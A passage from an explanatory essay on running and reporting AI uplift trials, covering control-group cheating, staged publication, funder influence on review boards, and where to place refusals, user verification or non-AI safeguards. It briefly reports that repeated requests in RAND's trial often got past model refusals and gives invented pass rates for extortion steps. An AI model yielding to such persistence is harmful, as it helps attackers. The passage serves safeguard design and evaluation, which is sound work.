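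Realistic incentives, such as a prize for a successful extortion, would make volunteers try harder, but they would also give those without AI a reason to use it secretly. Paskov and colleagues report several remedies, including restricted laptops and an amnesty after the study for people who admit to cheating. In Active Site's trial, which blocked AI on its devices and network, four of the 76 people in the control group said they had occasionally used it anyway.

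The researchers would then have to decide what to publish. The best plans could help criminals, and even the finding that one requirement stops most people could show criminals where to direct their efforts. But if the researchers keep everything secret, outsiders can't judge the work. Paskov and colleagues suggest giving different audiences different amounts of detail. The public version could include the number of volunteers, the time they had, the pass rates and the grading rules. It should also state which effects the trial was too small to detect, as recommended by *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI safety tests. Vetted reviewers could also read the plans.

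An independent board could decide what goes into each version. Active Site's advisory board assessed the risks of publishing and authorized publication. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on that board, and one of these funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. A board without funders' representatives would be more convincing if the results were bad for a developer.

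### Choosing safeguards from the results

Murray and colleagues point out that finding the bottlenecks in an attack lets developers focus safeguards on them. But the hardest requirement isn't always the best place for a safeguard, because it also matters how much AI helps with that requirement.

Suppose that, in the invented extortion case, AI raises the pass rate for hacking from 50% to 90% and the rate for monetization from 20% to 60%. The rate of full completion would rise from 1% to 5.4%. It would then fall to 3% if the model refused all help with hacking, or to 1.8% if it refused all help with monetization instead. Refusing help with laundering would also inconvenience few honest users, while many security professionals need help with hacking.

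Refusals work best on a shared bottleneck, a step that every route to the harm requires and that people can't easily get help with elsewhere. They also have to withstand repeated requests. In RAND's trial, half of the people with AI met refusals, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. The refusals made people less efficient but didn't necessarily stop them. The extortion trial could include a group using the model with its normal safeguards, to measure how much of the uplift the safeguards remove.

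If the bottleneck is a skill that many honest people also need, verifying users makes more sense than refusing everyone. Anthropic's separate access terms for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 already work this way. The trial could help decide which kinds of assistance should be available only through the Mythos application process.

If getting paid is the bottleneck and AI hardly affects it, the most useful safeguards may lie outside AI. Cryptocurrency exchanges and the police could make ransoms harder to cash out. A measure that halved every attacker's chance of cashing out would halve the number of fully successful extortions, including those by people using open models or no AI. It wouldn't prevent the damage done before the ransom demand or stop a terrorist who doesn't want money. For biological attacks, a similar safeguard would be to make companies that sell synthetic DNA check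 their orders.
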